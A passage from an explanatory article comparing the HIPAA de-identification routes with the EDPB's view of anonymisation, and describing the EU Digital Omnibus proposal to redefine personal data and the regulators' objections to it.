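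Safe Harbor would have blocked Sweeney's match with the voter list, because it requires removing birth dates and full postal codes. But it does not measure uniqueness. If the hospital deletes the eight patients' districts and keeps their exact ages, the table meets Safe Harbor's requirements, although every patient is still unique by age. Release A is 2-anonymous but does not meet them, because it includes districts. A neighbour could learn the 42-year-old's outcome from either table.

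The second route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", taking into account other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. Trial linkages and estimates of population uniqueness are natural evidence for this conclusion. The guidance sets no numerical limit on the risk, so two experts can reach different conclusions about the same file.

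Expert determination is closer to the EDPB's contextual approach than Safe Harbor is, but it focuses on anticipated recipients, while the EDPB's list can also include hackers and rogue employees. Both HIPAA routes concern identification, and neither has a separate test for inference. Data that count as de-identified in the US can therefore still be personal data in the EU. The EDPB wants organisations to avoid the word "de-identified" when people remain identifiable.

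### The proposed change to the definition of personal data

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would write part of *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. According to PPC Land, another clause provides that data would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient has such means.

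In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the proposed clause goes beyond the court's ruling. Suppose a developer cannot identify the patients in a release but is likely to pass it to an insurer that can. As the EDPB reads the ruling, the release is personal data for the developer too. Under the proposed clause, the insurer's ability to identify patients would not alone make the release personal data for the developer, so the developer could treat it as anonymous after testing only its own ability to identify them.

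Negotiations were still under way in July 2026, when the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) wrote that they "focus (or have focused)" on the concept of personal data. This wording leaves it unclear whether the change was still under discussion. The EDPB's draft applies the existing definition.
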